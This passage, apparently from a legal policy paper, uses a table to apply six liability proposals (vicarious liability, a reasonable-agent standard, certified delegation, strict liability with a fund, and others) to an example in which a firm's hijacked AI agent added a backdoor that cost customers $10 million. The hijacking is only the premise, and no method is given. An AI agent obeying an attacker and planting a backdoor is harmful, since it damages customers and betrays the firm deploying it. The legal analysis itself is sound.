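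### The proposals applied to one hijacking

The table applies the proposals to the earlier example of a software firm whose hijacked agent added a backdoor, causing customers $10 million in damaged machines and lost business. Most of the proposals would leave the missing attacker's share of the damages to state law. Only strict liability with joint responsibility or a fund clearly deals with it. If the customers had lost only money, none of the six proposals would help them much unless lawmakers also relaxed the economic loss rule.

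| Proposal | Who would probably pay | Main evidence needed | Who bears the attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | The deployer | What the agent did, and that a human doing the same would have been careless | Depends on state law |
| Reasonable Agent standard | The vendor, and the deployer if it knowingly switched off safeguards | The session log and the design of the approval steps | Depends on state law |
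| Operational Agency | Each party whose decisions were at fault | The session log, design records and test results | Depends on state law |
| Certified delegation | Mainly the vendor, and the deployer if it overrode a required warning | The certification requirements and the agent's logs | Depends on state law, with insurance or a bond to help pay |
| Strict liability with insurance or a fund | The vendor and the deployer, each for the full amount, or the fund | That the agent added the backdoor and the backdoor caused the loss | The companies, their insurers or the fund |
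| Safe harbour | The vendor, unless it followed approved practices | Development records and security audits | Depends on state law |
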